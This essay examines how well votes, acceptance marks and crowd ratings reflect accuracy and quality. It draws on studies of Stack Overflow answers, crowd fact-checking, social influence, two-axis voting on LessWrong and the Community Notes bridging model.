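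Researchers can avoid the circle by asking readers directly. Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*, showed 91 people three imitation Stack Overflow pages, each with a question about Python and three answers. The researchers wrote the programs on each page to do the same job but varied the explanatory notes. Some programs had blocks of notes on separate lines, some had short notes at the ends of lines, and some had none. Participants rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 7.

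| Average rating | Blocks of explanation | Short notes | No notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 novices | 5.60 | 4.70 | 4.07 |
| 61 more experienced programmers | 5.48 | 5.10 | 4.39 |

All the programs worked, so one correct answer can be much less helpful than another. Voters who checked only whether code ran would miss this difference.

Some participants, chosen at random, also saw scores of 10, 3 and 0 beside the first, second and third answers. Neither the scores nor the order had a detectable effect on the ratings. The researchers had put the answers in random order, so the experiment can't show whether answers with high scores on the real site are more helpful. But it suggests that people who read every answer can judge for themselves. Reading every answer was easy with three short ones, and readers may rely more on the score when there are twenty.

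The asker's judgment is also evidence of whether an answer helped, because the asker had the problem and has often tried the solution. Figl and colleagues asked participants who had used Stack Overflow what mattered in choosing an answer. The mark showing that the asker had accepted the answer averaged 67 out of 100 for importance, while the author's reputation averaged 21.

But acceptance also affects the votes. In *The Synergy between Voting and Acceptance of Answers on StackOverflow*, Gantayat, Dhoolia and colleagues (2015) examined whether askers always accept the answer with the most votes. Figl and colleagues report that, in this study, once an asker accepted an answer, voters favoured it over alternatives that had previously had similar or higher scores. An accepted answer may therefore have the highest score because voters followed the asker.

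Cases where the accepted answer doesn't have the highest score are more informative. In *Unpinning the accepted answer from the top of the list of answers*, a user of TeX Stack Exchange, a site about typesetting software, counted 8,958 of them. That was 4 per cent of all questions, but the total includes questions with only one answer, where this couldn't happen. The user thought the higher-scoring answers were usually better. Another user looked at the list and found this far from clear.

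In 2021, Stack Overflow ran a test on questions where another answer had a higher score than the accepted one. The site had always put the accepted answer at the top of the page. In the test, half of users saw the accepted answer first and the other half saw the highest-scoring answer first. The share of users who copied something from the top answer was 6.9 per cent when it was the accepted answer and 11.2 per cent when it was the highest-scoring one.

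Each answer was tested in the top position, so position can't explain the gap. The test is good evidence that when voters and the asker disagree, later readers more often want what the voters chose. The overall benefit was smaller, because many people find the answer they want even when it is further down. The share of users who copied from or voted on any answer rose from 20.3 to 21.1 per cent. Stack Overflow made the new order permanent.

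Users could still see the scores during the test, so a high score may have persuaded some of them to copy an answer. Copying also shows only that someone wanted to use the answer, and the company didn't find out whether the code then worked.

Stack Overflow (2021) earlier counted 40.6 million copies in two weeks and found that posts with higher scores were copied more often on average. This is weaker evidence than the test, because high-scoring posts also have more readers and the company didn't adjust for that. But 86 per cent of the copies came from people who weren't logged in, so people who don't vote probably did most of the copying. Stack Overflow has since let new users cast some votes, which may make voters a little more like readers.

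Some low-scoring answers were useful too. One with a score of −2 was copied 288 times in those two weeks. It appeared to be a shorter version of the accepted answer, which had a score of 29 and was copied 493 times.

### Code that works but isn't safe

When an app connects to a bank, it should check the server's certificate, which shows that the server belongs to the bank. If the certificate has a problem, the connection fails and the programmer sees an error. A common fix is to make the app accept every certificate, which removes the error but also removes the protection against someone impersonating the bank.

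Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, checked 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code against a list of known weaknesses. The 644 answers they judged insecure had an average score of 14, while the 785 they judged secure had an average of 5.

The higher average for insecure answers doesn't necessarily mean that voters prefer insecure code, because a few very popular answers can raise an average a lot. When the researchers compared the answers by rank, they found no sign that either group tended to score higher (p = 0.97). Some of the gap in averages also arises because the discussions with insecure answers had about twice as many views. Per 10,000 views, the averages work out at about 3.8 points for insecure answers and 2.7 for secure ones.

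A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about an answer's security from its score. Acceptance is hardly more informative, because askers accepted 38 per cent of the secure answers and 37 per cent of the insecure ones. Even among answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation points, 34 per cent were insecure.

Fischer and colleagues suggest that programmers under time pressure vote for simple code that gets rid of an error. The largest group of near-identical insecure snippets contained 32 examples, all about making secure connections, and askers had accepted 13 of the answers. Only one answer warned against using the code in a finished product, six had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 had no warning.

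The researchers studied only code that appeared more than once on the site, so the share of insecure answers may differ for code that appeared only once. They also applied recent standards to old answers. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, four used TLS 1.0, an early version of the standard for secure connections. The first demonstration of a practical attack on it came in 2011, so people who upvoted those answers at the time may have judged them reasonably.

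*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) also concluded that users couldn't rely on the site's feedback system to identify secure code. Fischer and colleagues report that this earlier research found insecure snippets from the site in 196,403 Android apps. The readers who copied this code evidently found it useful, but it put their apps' users at risk.

Newer data can change results of this kind. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six studies of the security of Stack Overflow code and got significantly different results for four. They got similar results for the other two, including *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, which were both about the misuse of encryption in Java. Jallow and Bugiel think this may be because only specialists can find and fix such mistakes. They did not repeat the comparison of 785 secure and 644 insecure answers.

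One of the four studies whose results changed when repeated had originally found little difference in security between accepted answers and others. A slide presentation by Jallow (2025) reports that in the repeat, the software flagged 7.72 per cent of accepted answers as insecure and 6.61 per cent of the others. But only 11 per cent of the software's warnings were correct, so this is very weak evidence that accepted answers are less safe.

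The security studies and the copying test are compatible, because a high score can be good evidence that code solves the reader's immediate problem without being evidence that the code is safe.

### Health advice and product reviews

Bad health advice can take much longer to cause trouble than bad code. In 2018, the urologist Stacy Loeb and colleagues rated 150 YouTube videos about prostate cancer using established criteria for health information. Videos with better information tended to get fewer likes per view, a measure that removes much of the effect of exposure. Viewers may have liked videos for being reassuring or well made, qualities the ratings didn't measure.

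Shoppers who mark a product review as helpful often haven't bought the product yet. They can tell whether the review answers their questions, but not whether it is right. Lee and colleagues' study of Amazon reviews estimated quality after adjusting for position and earlier votes, but it had no data on whether buyers were later satisfied.

In 2009, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and three colleagues compared nearly identical reviews that Amazon reviewers had posted under different products. The copy whose star rating was closer to the product's average tended to get a larger share of "helpful" votes. Some of this difference may reflect a real difference in helpfulness, because the same text can describe one product better than another. But the result suggests that voters partly reward a review for agreeing with the majority. The study had no separate measure of helpfulness, so it can't show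 how often the votes led buyers to a good choice.

### How voters learn from mistakes

These cases differ in what voters can check and when they would discover a mistake.

| What people vote on | What a voter can check | When a mistake shows | Who suffers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code to stop a crash | Whether the program still crashes | Usually at once | The voter |
| Code for a secure connection | Whether the app connects | When somebody attacks the app | The app's users |
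| Advice on cancer screening | Very little | Years later, if ever | The voter |
| A review of a camera | Whether it answers the voter's questions | After buying the camera | The voter |

Votes should be most reliable in the first row. In the second, voters can test the code, but the test may mislead them. For example, an app that accepts every certificate connects without errors. The harm usually falls on people who have never seen the answer, so voters have less reason to look for a safer solution than if they had to pay for a break-in themselves.

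Even a person harmed by bad advice may not vote against it. A man who follows bad advice about screening may never find out that it was bad, because he can't know what would have happened otherwise. If he does find out, he is unlikely to change his vote on a video he watched years earlier.

None of the studies tested this explanation directly, and health videos differ from programming answers in many other ways. But one finding in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) fits the explanation. Among people who commented that an answer was out of date, askers were more likely than others to report an error from running the code. The researchers think this is because askers are more likely to have run the code.

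Users of other question-and-answer sites have made similar arguments about who can judge an answer. After Stack Overflow stopped putting accepted answers first, Stack Exchange let its other sites choose whether to do the same. In the discussion, one user argued that askers have a reason to try a solution, while other people often upvote an answer that merely looks convincing. A user of a site about inventing fictional worlds pointed out that askers there usually can't test the answers. The mathematics and physics sites chose to rank accepted answers by score, while the puzzle site kept them at the top. People who post puzzles usually know the solution, so their choice is probably better evidence than the votes.

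### When the facts change

An answer that voters tested carefully in 2012 may fail today because the software has changed. Zhang and colleagues searched Stack Overflow for answers with comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "obsolete", and found 52,177. For 58.4 per cent of them, the comment came within a day of the answer, so many were probably already out of date when they were posted.

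Obsolete answers often stayed unchanged even when someone noticed the problem quickly. In a sample of 669 answers that the researchers confirmed were obsolete, only 20.5 per cent were later updated, and in 6.3 per cent of cases somebody added a new answer. These changes took 118 days on average. The researchers also looked for askers who had moved their acceptance mark to a more current answer and found none.

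The study didn't compare the scores of obsolete and current answers, so it can't show whether voters favoured either kind. About 64 per cent of the obsolete answers still worked or applied in some situations, for instance for people with older software. A high score could therefore be a good guide for some readers but not for others.

Searching for comments also misses obsolete answers that nobody has complained about. A separate check avoided this by looking for answers that referred to official internet standards since replaced by newer ones. Of 10,793 such answers, only 5.7 per cent had been updated.

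An answer keeps its upvotes even after it stops working. Stack Overflow staff explained in 2022 that a vote from the site's first day counted as much as a new one. Older and more popular answers didn't get enough downvotes to offset years of upvotes, so it was hard for newer and possibly more accurate answers to rise. Most upvotes on answers with positive scores had come when the answer was at least two years old, so an answer that stays visible keeps adding to its lead.

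The staff proposed a "Trending" order in which votes lose value with age. They considered four formulas, the slowest of which halved a vote's value each year and ignored votes more than five years old. If one answer got 100 net votes three years ago and another got 20 six months ago, the slowest formula now gives the first 12.5 points and the second about 14, so the newer answer ranks first. The staff estimated that the four formulas would change the top answer on 7.5 to 13.2 per cent of eligible questions.

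Recent votes are also fewer, so a few of them can change the order a lot. One user in the test saw answers with scores of 806, 5, 16, 39, 90, 6, 7 and 1, in that order, and couldn't tell how far to trust the ranking because the site didn't show the adjusted scores. Another complained that the new order promoted mediocre answers that added nothing. A third liked it for JavaScript, a language that has changed a lot, because it moved simpler and more efficient solutions up. A fourth asked why downvotes should also count for less over time, since a bad solution doesn't get better as it gets older.

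Stack Overflow (2022) added Trending as an option for sorting answers that June and kept the ordinary score as the default. The company expected Trending to work better for JavaScript than for stable languages such as C. The staff had assumed that answers that were still correct would keep getting new votes, but one user pointed out that people sometimes return to an answer they upvoted years ago, find it useful again and cannot upvote it a second time.

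## Whether crowds can judge what is true

Most readers can't quickly test a news story the way a programmer can test an answer by running its code, so they have to judge it by whether it sounds right. Groups of ordinary people can judge accuracy fairly well when researchers recruit them, give them particular stories and ask whether each one is accurate. Voters on a website choose what to vote on and may not be thinking about accuracy. Most of the evidence that crowds can judge accuracy comes from recruited groups. Before *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022) examined a real platform, all research on crowd fact-checking had taken place in controlled settings.

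### Laypeople and fact-checkers

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles from a set that Facebook's software had picked out, mainly because they were likely to be misleading, widely shared, or about civic or health topics. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and gave each person 20 of the articles at random. These laypeople spent about 36 seconds on each article and read only the headline and opening lines. Half also saw the publisher's name.

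Everyone rated the articles on seven scales related to accuracy, and the researchers averaged the seven scores into one rating. They then formed politically balanced crowds of different sizes and compared each crowd's average rating with the fact-checkers' average.

The fact-checkers often disagreed. The correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings averaged 0.62 overall and 0.56 for political articles. They also sorted the articles into "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell". All three chose the same category for 49.3 per cent of the articles, and two out of three agreed on another 42 per cent.

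| Who rated the articles | Compared with | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fact-checker | Another fact-checker | 0.62 |
| 8 laypeople who saw the publisher | Average of the three fact-checkers | 0.58 |
| 12 laypeople who didn't see the publisher | Average of the three fact-checkers | 0.57 |
| 22 laypeople who saw the publisher | Average of the three fact-checkers | 0.66 |
| Average of four professional journalists | Average of the three fact-checkers | 0.81 |

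Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd could match the fact-checkers, because the figures for 8 and 12 laypeople were not significantly below 0.62. This comparison flatters the crowd. An average of three people's ratings contains less random error than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as closely as they agreed with each other, and all their ratings were equally spread out. The fourth person's correlation with the average would be

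0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.72

By this standard, 22 laypeople do almost as well as one fact-checker but fall well short of a panel of four journalists. That is still impressive for people who read a headline and did no research.

The crowd's ratings were also good at distinguishing articles the fact-checkers judged true from others. Given one article that the fact-checkers mostly called true and one that they didn't, a crowd of 26 people who were shown the publisher would rate the first higher 86 per cent of the time. The figure was at least 90 per cent for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 74 and 78 per cent for the rest.

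Individual laypeople often got articles wrong, so the result depends on averaging their ratings. Both people with more political knowledge and people who scored well on a test of analytical thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. Using only the better half of the raters roughly halved the number needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. But in crowds of 26, leaving out the weaker half made no significant difference.

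### A less favourable result

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, tested how well crowds judge fresh news. They chose 135 popular articles from low-quality sources, including left-leaning sources, right-leaning sources and sources with no clear slant. Ordinary Americans and professional fact-checkers judged the articles within 72 hours of publication, before most other outlets could have checked them. According to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, a summary from CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study, about 90 laypeople and six fact-checkers received each article. The researchers formed crowds of up to 25 from the laypeople's answers.

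They treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as the right one. Two of the researchers, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, report how often each method matched it:

| Method | Match | One fact-checker's match with the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random or politically balanced crowds, simple rules | Below 63% | 72.8% |
| Crowds with high political knowledge, simple rules | 64% | 72.8% |
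| Best machine-learning methods using crowd answers | 68% | 69.4% |

The last row has a different benchmark because it covers a different set of articles. The software almost closed the gap, but most of the machine-learning methods did no better than the simple rules.

The crowds in the earlier study also seem to have done better in absolute terms. Allen and colleagues used ratings from 26 people to classify articles as true or not, and the classifications were right about 74 per cent of the time on articles the fact-checkers disagreed about and 83 per cent of the time on the rest.

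Sanderson and Tucker suggest three main reasons for the difference. The articles in their study all came from low-quality sources, whereas Facebook's set included mainstream news, and in their unpublished research people were much better at judging mainstream articles. Many of Facebook's articles were also months or years old, so the truth about them was already well established. Finally, participants in Sanderson and Tucker's study got the full article instead of just the headline and opening, which affects people's judgements.

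How the researchers combined the answers may also matter. Allen and colleagues averaged graded ratings, which keeps the difference between "slightly doubtful" and "obviously false". The simple rules in the other study took the crowd's most common answer, which discards that difference. An upvote or downvote doesn't record the degree of doubt either.

The age of the articles probably matters most for voting on news, because people vote on a story while it is new, when they are least likely to have seen a fact-check of it. Some of the laypeople who rated old articles may have been remembering fact-checkers' findings, which don't yet exist for a new rumour. This helps to reconcile two later reviews. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* quotes Cameron Martel and colleagues, who think that fairly small lay crowds can approximate fact-checkers' judgements. Augenstein,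 Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, conclude that community efforts can't replace professionals. Both can be right if crowds are good at recognizing false stories but depend on others to investigate them.

### Do raters separate different kinds of accuracy?

A statement can be literally correct but imprecise, or accurate in every detail but misleading overall. In a doctoral thesis on crowd fact-checking, *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) argues that a single scale can't easily capture such differences. Soprano had people rate statements on seven dimensions of truthfulness and found that the separate ratings helped software predict whether a statement was true.

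Ratings on the seven scales in Allen and colleagues' study were strongly correlated. Their consistency score (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.96 out of 1, which implies an average correlation of about 0.77 between any two scales. Someone who thought an article was accurate tended to rate it highly on everything else too. The small differences between scales may still be useful to software, as Soprano's result suggests. But if people barely distinguish these qualities when they rate each one separately, they are unlikely to do so when they click an upvote or downvote arrow.

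### When people choose whether to respond

Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Social Correction on Social Media*, studied a situation closer to what happens on a website. They showed 150 Australian students 20 social media posts, half true and half false. For each post, the students said whether they thought the claim was true and how confident they were. They then wrote a comment endorsing or disputing it, and said whether they would post the comment if they saw the claim online.

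| Student's judgement | Would post the comment | Would not post it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim is false (dispute) | 323 comments, 79% right | 1,187 comments, 65% right |
| Claim is true (endorse) | 342 comments, 68% right | 990 comments, 71% right |

Students were much more accurate when they were willing to dispute a claim publicly than when they would have kept quiet. Willingness to endorse a claim did not predict accuracy, and nearly a third of the endorsements they would have posted supported false claims.

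The researchers think this is because wrongly disputing a claim is more embarrassing than wrongly endorsing one, so people wait until they feel sure before disputing a claim. Students' average confidence was 78 out of 100 for the disputes they would post and 71 for the endorsements. Overall, their ability to tell true claims from false ones did not differ significantly between the claims they would comment on and the rest.

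Because half the claims were true, the table also shows how strong each type of comment is as evidence. A dispute that someone would post multiplies the odds that a claim is false by 79/21, or about 3.8. An endorsement multiplies the odds that it is true by 68/32, or about 2.1. On a log scale, one dispute is worth about 1.7 endorsements, so a site that counted them equally would give disputes too little weight.

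It is doubtful whether this applies to downvotes. Disputing a claim in public puts the writer's reputation at risk, while an anonymous downvote carries little risk on most sites. People may therefore downvote on a hunch, and the comments the students would not have posted suggest that such hunches are less reliable. The students were also only imagining what they would do, and they had to judge every post, whereas many people on a real site would have scrolled past.

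### When people see each other's answers

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. If people estimate a number, and we measure errors by squaring the distance from the truth, then

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

where diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Suppose the true number is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their mean is 105, so the group's error is 5², or 25. The average individual error is (20² + 30²)/2, or 650, and the diversity is 25², or 625.

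If they then see each other's guesses and change them to 100 and 110, both move closer to the truth, and the average individual error falls to 50. But diversity also falls, to 25, so the group's error is still 25. Seeing other people's answers can improve individual guesses without improving the group's.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) found much the same pattern. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for being close. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average answer, all of its answers, or nothing.

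Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of their range. For example, if a group's guesses about the number of murders narrow to between 150 and 180, when the real number was 198, an outside observer will be fairly sure of a wrong answer. The students also became more confident, although their groups were no more accurate. The harm was smaller on easier questions.

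Other experiments are more encouraging. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) put people into single-party groups, where one might expect shared bias to get worse. Inverse reports that the two online experiments had 2,240 participants. People answered questions, saw their peers' average answer and could then revise their own. Their answers became more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together, even though nobody had seen an answer from the other party.

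In the GW School of Media and Public Affairs' *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker cautions that the participants were trying to be accurate. People who want to stir up controversy might respond differently. So might people who want to show loyalty, which is a common reason to vote in a political forum.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to explain why such experiments produce different results. They reanalysed four of them, with 2,885 participants in total, and found that the effect of social influence depends on how the first guesses are spread. In many tasks, most people guess too low and a few guess far too high. In the Zurich study, the average first guess for the number of murders was 838, but the median was 170.

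Almaatouq and colleagues describe a group's final answer as

w × (one influential person's first guess) + (1 − w) × (average of everybody's first guesses)

where w is the influential person's extra weight. Suppose the truth is 200, nine people guess 170 and one guesses 3,000. The plain average is 453. If one of the nine has a weight of one-third, the answer falls to about 359, which is closer. The group would do worse if the person who guessed 3,000 had the influence, but there is only a one in ten chance of that. When the first guesses contain no such extremes, the researchers found that groups do better if everyone has a similar amount of influence.

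The encouraging experiments are less relevant to voting. Seeing other people's answers can help a group by moderating wild numerical guesses, but a yes-or-no question doesn't allow extreme answers. Voters who see each other's votes therefore lose independence and get little of this benefit.

How people see others' judgments also affects how well they judge truth. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, people judged whether news was true and then learned what others thought. Their judgments were more likely to improve when they exchanged probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, whatever their politics. A yes-or-no answer looks the same from someone who is 55 per cent sure as from someone who is 99 per cent sure, and a displayed vote score hides the same difference.

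Discussion can improve a crowd's judgment more than adding people can, because people can give each other reasons. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017) reports an experiment in which 5,180 people at a live event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Some then debated the questions in small groups and agreed on answers. Combining the answers of as few as four groups gave a better estimate than combining the answers of thousands of individuals. The groups didn't influence each other, so their errors could still cancel out. A comment thread also allows discussion, but everyone is in the same thread, so their errors may not cancel out in this way.

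### When the majority is wrong

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people say it is Philadelphia because that is the state's best-known city. Asking more people doesn't help, since most of them make the same mistake for the same reason.

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the right answer even when most people get it wrong. Each person answers the question and predicts how popular each answer will be. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

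*Incorporating Surprisingly Popular Algorithm and Euclidean Distance-based Adaptive Topology into PSO* (2021), a computer science paper that borrows the method, uses an example in which 80 per cent of people say yes and 20 per cent say no. Those who say yes assume that nearly everybody agrees with them. Those who say no know about Harrisburg and know that many people don't. Suppose the first group predicts that 95 per cent will say yes and the second predicts 80 per cent.

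| | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average prediction | 92% | 8% |
| Actual answers | 80% | 20% |
| Difference | −12 points | +12 points |

"No" loses the vote but is surprisingly popular, so the method chooses it.

If Philadelphia were the capital, even more people would say yes, perhaps 95 per cent instead of 80. People who aren't sure whether it is the capital will predict a figure between the two. Because it isn't, the actual share who say yes falls below the average prediction. The same reasoning applies to other questions, so a wrong answer can be popular but should get fewer votes than people expect.

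*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) develops a related method and applies it to three studies of state capitals. The model uses people's answers and predictions to estimate how likely a city would seem to be the capital to someone without specific knowledge. These estimates were moderately correlated (0.48 to 0.55) with the number of search results for the city and state together. This suggests that people start by assuming a famous city is the capital, which supports the explanation of the Philadelphia mistake.

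The method needs some people who know the right answer and can predict the common mistake. It can fail when a minority view is more common than people expect for some reason other than its being right. Suppose 10 per cent of people believe a false rumour about a vaccine, and everybody, including the believers, predicts 5 per cent. The rumour is then surprisingly popular, so the method would count it as true.

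To use this method, a website would have to ask each voter to predict the score and hide it until they had done so, since anyone who could see the total would copy it. That is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to vote. But the method shows that when a mistake is common, a vote score lacks information readers need, namely how many votes the claim would get if it were false.

### What ordinary voting leaves out

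The fact-checking experiments explicitly asked people about accuracy, which makes the answers easier to interpret. Allen and colleagues also cite research in which people became more careful about what they shared after being asked to rate accuracy. An arrow beside a post doesn't prompt anyone to think about whether the post is true.

The researchers also decided who rated what. Suppose 1,000 people read a false article and 100 of them believe it. If half of the believers upvote it and 3 per cent of the other 900 downvote it, the article gets 50 upvotes and 27 downvotes, for a score of +23. If the site instead asked 26 readers at random, about 23 would say it was false. Allen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where people choose what to rate, as on Twitter's Birdwatch (later Community Notes), partly because organized groups could target particular posts. David Rand, one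 of the researchers, told ZME Science that he worried even more that hardly anyone would rate things.

Political balance lets opposite biases cancel. Suppose an article deserves a 4 on a seven-point scale, but its political supporters rate it one point too high and its opponents one point too low. A balanced crowd's average rating is 4, while a forum with nine supporters for every opponent averages 4.8. Balance had a less obvious effect in the actual data, where all-Democrat crowds agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as balanced crowds did, and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers less. A balanced crowd can also share a prejudice, and Allen and colleagues worry about majorities endorsing falsehoods about minorities.

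Finally, participants in the fact-checking studies answered without seeing a running total, so they couldn't copy it. This is the easiest of the four conditions for a website to meet, because it only has to hide the score from each user until they have voted.

No experiment described here removed these conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most. Sites can, however, pay raters instead of relying on volunteers. At the rates Allen and colleagues paid, ten ratings of an article's accuracy cost about 90 cents.

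## Ways of separating agreement from quality

Paying raters makes sense for a few hundred news articles, but not for a forum that gets thousands of comments a day. It is cheaper to keep reader voting and change the buttons or the way votes are counted. Some forums now have a separate button for agreement. The social network X asks its raters a single question about helpfulness and discounts support that comes from only one side.

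### A second pair of arrows

In 2008, a Hacker News user proposed adding small left and right arrows to each comment for agreement and disagreement. The user disliked downvoting to disagree, because a downvote lowers the comment on the page and takes karma from its author, but admitted doing so when a comment they thought was wrong ranked too high. A second pair of arrows would let them register disagreement and still upvote a comment for being well put.

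Someone replied that only three cases matter in practice: a good comment you agree with, a good comment you disagree with, and a bad comment. One pair of voting arrows could handle those if people upvoted the first two. The proposer answered that people can also agree with a comment that is too trite or repetitive to deserve an upvote.

LessWrong introduced two-axis voting on all new comment threads in 2022, after trying it on more than 15 threads, and the Effective Altruism Forum followed about two months later. On both sites, readers use one vote to show whether they think a comment deserves appreciation and more readers, and this vote affects the author's karma. They use a second vote to show whether they agree with the comment, which affects neither karma nor the order of comments.

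Strong votes count for more on both axes, so the agreement score doesn't show how many people agree. One user saw a comment's agreement score fall to −10 after a single vote. GreaterWrong, another interface to LessWrong, instead shows the ratio of "agree" to "disagree" votes, such as 10 to 1. A ratio probably suits agreement better than a total, since a reader's lack of opinion on a claim isn't evidence against it.

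The pair of scores can also be hard to interpret. One user whose comment had +8 karma and −9 agreement couldn't tell whether people found it good but wrong, or whether different people had voted on each axis.

### Objections at the launch

Some users complained about the effort of making two judgements about every comment and thinking about the difference between them. Each axis has five settings (strong or ordinary in either direction, or no vote), which makes 25 combinations. One alternative was a single four-way button that would record both judgements with one click. Defenders of separate votes replied that nobody has to cast both. A reader can upvote an expert's explanation without claiming to know whether it is right, which the four-way button wouldn't allow.

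Another user had hoped for buttons marked "true" and "false". They feared that "agree" would measure how closely an author resembled the crowd, and found negative agreement scores more discouraging than downvotes. Others replied that agreeing with a comment just means thinking it is true. That definition works for claims about the world but not for claims about the speaker. If someone writes "I see a parrot", a reader elsewhere can believe it without seeing a parrot, and so might click either "agree" or "disagree". A comment that makes five claims is also hard to vote on, because it gets only one agreement score.

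Changing the label might help with the parrot, but the score still wouldn't measure truth, because a mistaken voter would click "true" as readily as "agree".

A third complaint was that agreement should affect the ranking, because people have good reason to recommend comments they think are right. This is also the defence of mixed votes. A member of the LessWrong team accepted this argument for threads that need an answer, but expected people to give the right answer karma anyway. In threads that explore a topic, they wanted to reward new information, and thought that ranking by agreement would lead towards an echo chamber.

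One LessWrong user joked about having little incentive to stop upvoting comments they agreed with, since agreement votes affect neither karma nor visibility. This is a real weakness of the design, which works only if voters choose to judge quality separately from agreement.

*Lauren Maria's Shortform* objects that a disagreement button lets people disagree without giving a reason. A downvote does too, but with a disagreement vote the author can at least see that the objection is about agreement rather than quality.

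### How far the two scores diverge

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one user wrote that they couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with something and still wanting more people to see it. Other users upvoted that comment and voted to disagree with it.

Such cases seem to be exceptions. Later in 2022, a user compared the two scores across the forum and found that they were strongly related. Readers suggested that people may overrate comments they agree with, or that true comments may tend to attract both kinds of vote. They also noted that popular threads have more readers, which raises both totals.

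The last explanation could account for much of the correlation. Suppose half of all comments have 100 readers and half have 1,000. Karma equals either 4 or 6 per cent of the number of readers, agreement also equals either 4 or 6 per cent, and every combination is equally common. The two rates are then independent, yet the correlation between the two totals is 0.91. To find out how often voters separate the two judgements, researchers would need each person's pair of votes, or at least the number of readers.

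One reader noticed that the comments with the highest agreement scores were all defences against questions or criticism, mostly of the movement's leaders or their decisions. Agreement votes on these comments may have expressed solidarity as well as belief.

Two-axis voting measures agreement separately and probably makes karma depend less on it. Karma still reflects a mix of helpfulness, liking, community norms and voters' wish for more people to read a comment.

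### Bridging

Bridging rewards approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note to everyone only if the note scores high enough.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the model behind the score:

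predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant reflects how favourable ratings are overall, and the rater term reflects how lenient that rater is. Each viewpoint is a positive or negative number. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints is positive when they are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The note term is the approval left after accounting for these, and X uses it to decide whether to display the note.

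The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, then looks for the constant, rater terms, note terms and viewpoints that best reproduce all the ratings. It also penalizes large values, and the penalty is five times heavier for the first three than for viewpoints. The model therefore uses viewpoints to explain as much of the ratings as possible, and a note needs support from raters with different viewpoints to get a high note term.

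A note qualifies for display if its note term is at least 0.40. Its status is "not helpful" at −0.08 or below and "needs more ratings" in between. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (November 2026) gives the same thresholds. X has added further models and checks, which Andreou and Sirivianos describe in *Two Fault Lines* (2026), so reaching 0.40 in the basic model doesn't guarantee display.

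Suppose 80 raters on the left and 20 on the right rate two notes. The constant is 0.2, every rater term is 0, and the viewpoints are +1 for the left and −1 for the right. The example omits the penalties to keep the arithmetic simple. They would lower both note terms somewhat but not change the result.

| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
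| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Approval ratio | 80% | 80% |
| Net votes | +60 | +60 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reaches 0.40 | No | Yes |

For note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 from the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 from the right, which matches the ratings exactly. In this simplified case,

note term = (approval on the left + approval on the right) / 2 − 0.2

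Each side counts equally, however many raters it has. Another thousand supporters on the left wouldn't help note A.

The same formula shows that bridging doesn't test whether a note is true. If 95 per cent of the left and 20 per cent of the right find an accurate note helpful, its note term is 0.375, which is below the threshold. A false note that 65 per cent of each side finds helpful gets 0.45 and passes. Bridging removes much of the agreement that comes from one side, but it can't remove a mistake that both sides share. Wojcik and colleagues also point out that readers may reject a well-sourced note because it sounds combative.

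### Which disagreement to bridge

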